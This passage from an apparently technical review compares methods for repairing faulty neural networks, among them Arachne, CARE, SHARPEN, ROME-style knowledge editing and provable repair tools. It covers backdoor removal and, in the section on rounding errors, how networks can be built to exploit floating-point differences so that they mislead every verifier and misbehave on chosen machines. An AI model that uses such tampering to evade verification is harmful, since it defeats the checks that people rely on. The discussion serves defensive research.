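Sohn and colleagues tested the first version of Arachne by trying to correct a single misclassified image in each of 30 runs. With the full score, Arachne succeeded in 63% of runs on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. With the gradient alone, it succeeded in 27% and 20%. With random selection, it never succeeded. However, the gradient and random methods could change only one weight, while the full score usually selected several, so random selection may have failed because one weight was too few.

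The later version gave each method about the same number of weights, between 8 and 14 depending on the network. The first figure in each cell is the share of the targeted errors that the patch corrected, and the second is the share of correct images that it broke:

| Network | Full score | Gradient alone | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% / 3.1% | 13.6% / 5.9% | 1.7% / 0.1% |
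| Clothing | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.8% | 5.4% / 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 13.0% / 0.7% | 10.7% / 0.8% | 0.9% / 0.0% |

Patching random weights now corrected some errors, and on clothing it corrected more than half as many as patching with the full score. The gradient alone corrected more errors than the full score on two of the three networks. The full score's clearest advantage over the gradient was on CIFAR-10, where the patched network classified 14 fewer test images correctly with the full score and 103 fewer with the gradient. With random weights it classified nine more correctly, because the patch hardly changed anything.

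### CARE's twelve tasks

Sun and colleagues ran CARE's search on twelve tasks with four selections of weights: those of the neurons with the highest causal scores, those of the neurons with the largest gradients, those of random neurons, and all weights. The table averages their results for each kind of fault. Accuracy losses are in percentage points:

| Selection | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost | Backdoor success removed | Accuracy lost | Safety violations removed |
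|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal score | 61.9% | 1.5 | 99.5% | none | 99.8% |
| Gradient | 73.6% | 17.8 | 27.4% | 0.2 | 35.7% |
| Random | 73.7% | 11.8 | 6.4% | 2.3 | 24.4% |
| All weights | 67.8% | 20.1 | 36.2% | 0.4 | 74.2% |

Repairing random neurons reduced unfairness more than repairing CARE's neurons did on four of the six fairness tasks, but accuracy on those four fell by 10 to 19 points. A network that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups alike. In the census data, always predicting an income of no more than $50,000 is right about 76% of the time, and the income classifier's accuracy after repair with random neurons was between 74% and 78%. The search may therefore have removed the unfairness mainly by making the network ignore its inputs.

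Repairing randomly chosen neurons almost always failed on backdoors and never reduced the attack success rate by more than 10%, while repairing the neurons CARE selected reduced it by at least 98%. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the choice of neurons affects whether a repair is possible, at least with this search.

The results for all weights are harder to interpret. Any patch to CARE's neurons is also a patch to the whole network, so the best patch to all weights must score at least as well on the search's own fitness function. If the search over all weights ended with a worse score, it had failed to find the best patch. Sun and colleagues gave it only as much time as CARE had used, and report that it had not converged. The comparison shows that localisation helps a swarm of 20 candidates find a good patch quickly, but not that the other weights should stay fixed. Gradient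 descent can adjust millions of weights at once, and methods that use it on the whole network corrected the most errors in the comparison by You and colleagues.

### Top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons

The other Sun and colleagues, who developed SHARPEN, compared its top-ranked neurons with the same number of random and bottom-ranked ones. The table shows how much each repair reduced the fault:

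| Task | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial images, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unfairness by race, census | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

These differences are large, and loss of accuracy does not explain them, since changing the top-ranked neurons reduced accuracy by at most 2.4%. But a neuron may rank at the bottom simply because it has little effect on any output. A harder test would compare the top-ranked neurons with others that affect the output just as strongly but have low scores for the fault. Sun and colleagues suggest that the bottom-ranked neurons matter more for the network's normal work. That fits the census task, where changing them reduced accuracy by 3%, but not the two image tasks, where accuracy fell by less than 0.2%.

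For the backdoor, SHARPEN scores neurons by comparing the attacked network with its clean version, so its ranking may come close to finding the neurons that caused the fault.

Sun and colleagues also replaced SHARPEN's search program with another, RACOS, on the fairness tasks. RACOS reduced unfairness by 87% on average, compared with 78% for the original program, although accuracy fell by 3.0% instead of 1.8%. They conclude that the repair depends largely on identifying the right neurons. But they ran both programs only on the top-ranked neurons. Separating the effect of the location from that of the search would also require running RACOS on random neurons.

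Arachne, CARE and SHARPEN were each tested by their own developers, and Vares and Johnson point out that causal repair has no standard benchmark. Research on language models is therefore useful here, because it includes tests of localisation methods by groups that did not develop them.

### Where a language model stores a fact

Language models can repeat outdated or false facts, and several editing methods correct them by changing a few weights. *ROME*, one of the best known, changes the feed-forward part of a single layer, the part that processes each word separately. Its developers chose the layer by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

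1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the name "Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers seem to carry.

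In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this method on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They traced each fact, then used *ROME* to replace it with a false one, editing one layer at a time. Editing did not work better in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

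Hase and colleagues found that *ROME* succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but not where best to change it.

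### Better edits at random locations

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) showed how a weak edit can make a location look special. They studied an earlier method that makes a language model more truthful by editing its attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between words. The method uses probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations of each selected head.

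With this edit, the selected heads did much better than 16 sets of random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. But the method uses the same activations to select the heads and to calculate the numbers it adds, so the edit may be bad at heads where the probe works badly. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The selected heads now did about as well as training at all 1,024 heads, but the random heads that had failed before often did just as well. Without that comparison, the selected heads' result would have looked like excellent evidence for localisation. Wang and Veitch also tested 24 single heads chosen at random. Five were as effective as training at all heads, and the probes had ranked none of the five highly.

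This experiment covered one model and one kind of behaviour, and its main check for side effects was whether the answers remained informative. It still shows a weakness in how repair tools are tested. Repairs to random neurons may have failed in CARE's and SHARPEN's tests because those neurons have no influence on the fault, or because a short search couldn't find the right change. A stronger search for changes to the random neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

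### Evidence from 2026

Newer work suggests that tracing can find a rough region but not an exact layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing a model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and getting layers 16, 12 and 20. Other results tended to fall in a similar region, but someone who wants to edit a single layer still wouldn't know which to choose.

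Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models, which write left to right, with models that start from blanks and fill them in over several steps. In both kinds, tracing identified the early and middle layers at the last word of the subject's name. Edits also worked best in roughly this region, but the best layers for editing did not exactly match the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose them by measuring how well edits worked.

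An edit can fail even at the right location. In tests on models that fill in blanks, edits worked for one-word answers but often failed for longer ones. The edit had been optimised only for the case where the whole answer was blank, but the model also has to continue from partly filled answers. Including those cases in the optimisation restored much of the performance without changing the edit's location.

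These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts the best layer for editing it. They too accepted that tracing had helped identify the last word of the subject as a good place to edit. None of this work concerns faults like those of ACAS Xu, and a fact in a language model may be spread more widely than a fault in a small classifier.

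### Localisation as a way to limit side effects

Supporters of targeted patches can reply that they don't need to find the cause. Arachne's revised score favours weights that matter for failing inputs but not for passing ones. The score predicts side effects, which can be useful even if those weights did not produce the fault.

In the small network, for example, changing the output bias moves every output, so the output weight on h3 is a better place to correct the failure at x = 3, whichever number produced the fault.

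CARE's fairness results support this reply, since changing the neurons it selected reduced accuracy far less than changing the alternatives. But Sun and colleagues had set α, the importance of accuracy in the search, to suit CARE's neurons. With a higher α, changing random neurons might have reduced accuracy less and also removed less unfairness. Arachne's results have a similar problem, because changing random weights caused the fewest new misclassifications but also corrected the fewest existing ones. A fair test would vary α for every selection method and compare the damage at the same level of repair.

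The evidence from language models is less favourable. Hase and colleagues also measured whether an edit changed the model's answers about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris. Tracing was no better at predicting which layers could be edited with little of this side effect.

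## What a guarantee costs and what it covers

The two sides also disagree about whether a proved repair serves users better than a tested one. For a point repair, the proof adds little, because running the patched network on every listed input shows whether the property holds. PRDNN and APRNN have the advantage that they either correct every listed input or report failure, while I-REPAIR often corrects fewer than half. But users also care about how well the repaired network performs on other inputs and how long the repair takes.

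### The price in accuracy and time

Ma and colleagues tested their own tool, ProRepair, against the other provable methods and I-REPAIR. The table shows three of their 24 backdoor settings, each with 50 listed images. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy on other images with the trigger (generalisation) and time taken. ResNet18 and VGG11 are image classifiers with 18 and 11 layers.

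| Setting | Before repair | ProRepair | PRDNN | APRNN | I-REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, VGG11, white square | 98% / 8% | 97% / 95%, 1.4 s | 23% / 16%, 96 min | 20% / 18%, 4 min | 97% / 67%, 1.2 s |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18, Blend | 99% / 1% | 97% / 90%, 1.3 s | 62% / 10%, 5.3 h | 58% / 7%, 23 min | 93% / 7%, 4.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, white square | 94% / 12% | 91% / 90%, 1.2 s | 92% / 37%, 94 min | 93% / 30%, 29 min | 85% / 57%, 3.6 s |

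The published results cover 24 settings. On average, PRDNN lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the ResNet18 networks and APRNN by 12, while both lowered it by 63 on the VGG networks. In the worst case, APRNN corrected all 50 listed images but reduced a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy on clean images from 98% to 5%. The repairs also generalised poorly. On average, networks repaired with PRDNN classified 18% of other triggered images correctly, and those repaired with APRNN classified 16% correctly. PRDNN ran out of memory in three settings, where it needed more than 256 gigabytes, and APRNN found no solution in two.

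ProRepair lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on average, reached 73% on other triggered images and took at most 2.3 seconds. I-REPAIR, a heuristic method, lowered accuracy by about six points, a smaller drop than two of the provable methods caused. In the first row of the table, it also generalised better and ran faster than both of them.

Part of ProRepair's lead seems to come from its box of safe features, a technique from verification. When Ma and colleagues replaced the box with a single point found by gradient descent, accuracy stayed high, but the repaired networks generalised less well to inputs that no proof covered. A single point that gives the right output may lie right next to points that don't, whereas the centre of a safe box is surrounded by points that do.

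In a second comparison, the methods repaired digit classifiers that failed on damaged images. There were 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and stripes, and each repair had to correct 100 listed images. These are the averages for one small network, with the results for fog shown separately:

| Method | Clean images | Other damaged images | Other foggy images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | 23.2% | – |
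| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 81.9% | 1.6 s |
| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 30.0% | 5 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 56.2% | 100 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 23.2% | 32 min |

All four methods corrected every listed image. REASSURE lost no accuracy but corrected almost nothing outside the list, and Ma and colleagues compare it to a look-up table.

The gains on fog, 33 points for APRNN and 7 for PRDNN, are fairly close to those that APRNN's developers reported. The backdoor figures come only from Ma and colleagues, and PRDNN and APRNN might do better on backdoors if their own developers chose which layers to change.

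### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in the stated set. Either of two patches to the small network, raising the output weight on h1 to −1 or raising the output bias to 2, ensures that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 3. If a sensor then sends the reading 3.1, slightly outside this range, the output is 1.9 with the first patch and −0.2 with the second. The user could not have learned from the two proofs which patch was safer.

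The property may also fail to express what its author wants. If we set all three output weights of the small network to 0, the property holds, but only because the network outputs 1 for every input.

Ma and colleagues say a property can come from a user, who turns a failure seen in operation into a requirement on that one input, or from developers, who write a general rule. Their example of a rule is that a collision avoidance network must advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is farther away than some distance and slower than some speed. Someone has to choose those two numbers, and no proof can show that the choice was right. ProRepair made 36 ACAS Xu networks satisfy the strict form of property 2, although violations of the original, weaker rule had turned out to be acceptable. That result does not show whether the repaired networks give better advice.

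Side effects are the third gap, as the traffic-sign classifier with 5% accuracy shows. A user can protect some of the network's behaviour by adding it to the list of properties, but this makes the repair harder. When Ma and colleagues raised the number of listed images from 10 to 100, PRDNN and APRNN generalised better but more often ran out of memory or found no solution.

### Rounding errors

Proofs about networks usually treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers store numbers in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round the results of calculations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that the resulting rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee, and describes how to construct images that exploit them.

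In the small network, the smallest change to the weight on h1 that corrects the failure at x = 3 sets this weight to −5/3, which makes f(3) exactly 0. In double precision, a common format with about 16 significant digits, a computer can't store −5/3 exactly, so it stores a number about 7 · 10⁻¹⁷ lower. If the processor rounds after multiplying this weight by 3, it gets −5, and the output is 0 as required. Some processors can multiply and add in one step and round only once. If such a processor first adds up the other terms, which come to 5, the output is about −2 · 10⁻¹⁶, and the network breaks the property.

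Repairs that make the smallest possible change are especially prone to this problem because they usually bring some output exactly to its limit. Requiring a small margin, such as f(x) ≥ 0.001, would allow for an error of this size.

A margin may not be enough against an attacker. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the order of operations can greatly affect the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format can't store 2⁵³ + 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can vary between machines, and even between runs on the same machine when it does many calculations in parallel.

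Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running. These networks behave well in exact arithmetic but can behave arbitrarily badly on a chosen type of machine. They misled every verifier in the experiments. This matters for backdoor repair, where Ma and colleagues assume the network came from a third party who may have tampered with it. The danger is probably much smaller for a network that its owner trained.

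A search for counterexamples that runs the deployed program includes its rounding, although it can still miss a counterexample. A proof can also include the rounding if the verifier models the arithmetic the program actually uses. Running the network in fixed-point arithmetic makes the rounding error easier to limit.

### The case for fixing the data

Other researchers think that most errors come from flaws in the data or the training, so the best repair is to correct those flaws and train the whole network further. The tool HUDD, for example, groups the failing images by the network's internal response to them, then picks similar images from a separate collection and retrains the network with them. DeepRepair learns the appearance of the failing images and applies it to other images, so that the network can train on many more examples of the problem. FSGMix also creates altered training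 images, guided by a few failures.

The 16-method comparison by You and colleagues supports this view for ordinary misclassifications. They collected 36 repair methods and tested the recent ones they could reproduce and adapt. They applied each method to up to five image classifiers, for handwritten digits, faces, CIFAR-10, a variant of CIFAR-10 with both colour and grey images, and ImageNet. Some earlier papers had used test images for the repair, which makes the results look better than they are. You and colleagues used separate images for repair, choosing the best version and final testing, and ran each repair three times.

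They sorted the methods by what each one changes:

| What the method changes | Methods | Errors corrected | Relative change in accuracy | Test inputs newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6 | 19.5% | +0.3% | 1.9% |
| Layers | 2 | 4.9% | −0.4% | 0.9% |
| Selected neurons or weights | 8 | 7.2% | −1.0% | 1.7% |

The error and accuracy figures are averages over the published result tables. You et al. give somewhat different averages in their text (14.8%, 6.0% and 7.3% for errors corrected), but the same ranking.

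The averages overstate how well the whole-network methods did. They leave out the five runs that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, all of which used whole-network methods. A single result, HUDD's 5% gain on the colour-and-grey images, also accounts for more than half of the group's total gain in accuracy. Still, fewer than one run in five corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and nearly all of those that did used whole-network methods.

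### Larger networks and side effects

The next table shows the share of errors that six of the methods corrected. The networks become more complex from top to bottom. A dash means that the method did not work on the network or reduced its accuracy by more than 10%.

| Images | Accuracy before | Apricot | HUDD | FSGMix | INNER | Arachne | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.9% | 74.0% | 50.8% | 17.8% | 21.9% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
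| Faces | 90.3% | 20.4% | 9.4% | 2.1% | 12.7% | 1.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Colour and grey | 65.5% | 2.6% | 28.6% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 4.3% | – |
| ImageNet | 71.7% | – | 0.7% | 13.0% | 8.9% | 0.3% | – |

You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. The results for Apricot and Arachne fit this conclusion, but HUDD did well on the second most complex network and FSGMix had its second-best result on the largest. The image datasets also differ in difficulty, so network size may be only part of the explanation. Size does affect repair time. Apricot took almost 14 hours on the digit network and 227 hours on CIFAR-10, while FSGMix took 9 minutes and 13 minutes.

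Methods that corrected many errors also tended to break many correct answers. On the colour-and-grey images, HUDD corrected about 990 errors and introduced about 660 new ones. Editable Training, which changes the training objective so that the network is easier to correct, corrected about 1,250 errors and introduced about as many new ones.

The effects on robustness were mixed. On the digit network, Apricot reduced the success of adversarial attacks by 70% and Editable Training by 80%, but Apricot made the face classifier easier to attack, and HUDD made all five networks easier to attack. Fairness usually changed little. The main exceptions were on the face classifier, where INNER reduced differences between racial groups by 34% and Apricot by 31%. 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to look for small changes to parts of a network, increased them by 44%.

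You et al. found that they could reduce side effects by taking a vote between the original and repaired networks, for example by averaging their scores. A proved repair would lose its guarantee this way, because the proof covers only the repaired network.

The comparison provides little evidence about provable repair. REASSURE and 3M-DNN were the only methods in the layer group. REASSURE worked on just two of the five networks, and You and colleagues measured how many *unlisted* errors each method corrects, which REASSURE is not designed to do. 3M-DNN took so much computation that they used it to repair only one part of each network. They listed but did not test PRDNN, APRNN, SpecRepair and Veritex, the last two of which use verification to help repair networks. They did not list ProRepair.

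### Why companies rarely use these tools

You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers from different fields for *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*. The problems they report include updates that break something that used to work, and systems that behave differently in testing and in use. The paper on the 16 methods, which shares three authors with the interview study, cites it for two reasons why industry has not adopted repair tools. Developers don't trust the published results, because each tool's creators used different data and set-ups. They also fear that a tool will correct some errors but reduce robustness or fairness, or change answers that were already right. I-REPAIR seems to justify both concerns, because it did far more damage in the common set-up than its creators' results had suggested.

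Other interviews suggest that these tools are little used. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn and Yang spoke with 18 people who work on computer vision and found that they generally didn't use the research tools that might have helped them. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers with practical experience, too few to represent the field. One had a model that recognised names from a certain ethnic group poorly, and used the familiar solution of finding more data with such names and retraining. Another doubted that a tool for testing, debugging and repair could keep up as datasets change.

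*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that companies that need high reliability want updates to break as little as possible, which is hard to control when the update depends on data. These companies therefore have a reason to want targeted repair.

### Which task favours which method

No direct comparison has settled whether retraining or provable repair works better. Ma et al. did not test tools like HUDD, and You et al. did not test region repair. Still, their two comparisons suggest that different methods suit different tasks.

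If a classifier makes many ordinary errors and its owner has suitable data, the evidence best supports training the whole network further. Apricot and Editable Training corrected the most errors on the small digit network, but they are slow and sometimes ruin larger networks. On ImageNet, FSGMix had the best combined result, correcting 13% of the errors and slightly raising accuracy.

If the owner has only a short list of failures and no training data, ProRepair has the best results so far, though only in its developers' own tests. I-REPAIR is an alternative if the owner has some correctly classified images and checks the result. If the network is small enough, REASSURE suits an owner who needs to correct its behavior on a few inputs and leave almost everything else unchanged.

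A safety rule over a whole region of inputs needs a proof, at least for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, which ProRepair repaired in seconds. You et al. recommend VeRe, 3M-DNN and REASSURE for tasks that require strict verification, but VeRe doesn't prove that its repairs are correct.

A team can also combine the methods by retraining for accuracy and then using a provable method to enforce the one rule that must not fail. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) describe retraining as a regular, scheduled task. Each retraining changes the weights, so the previous proof no longer applies and the team would have to repeat the second step.
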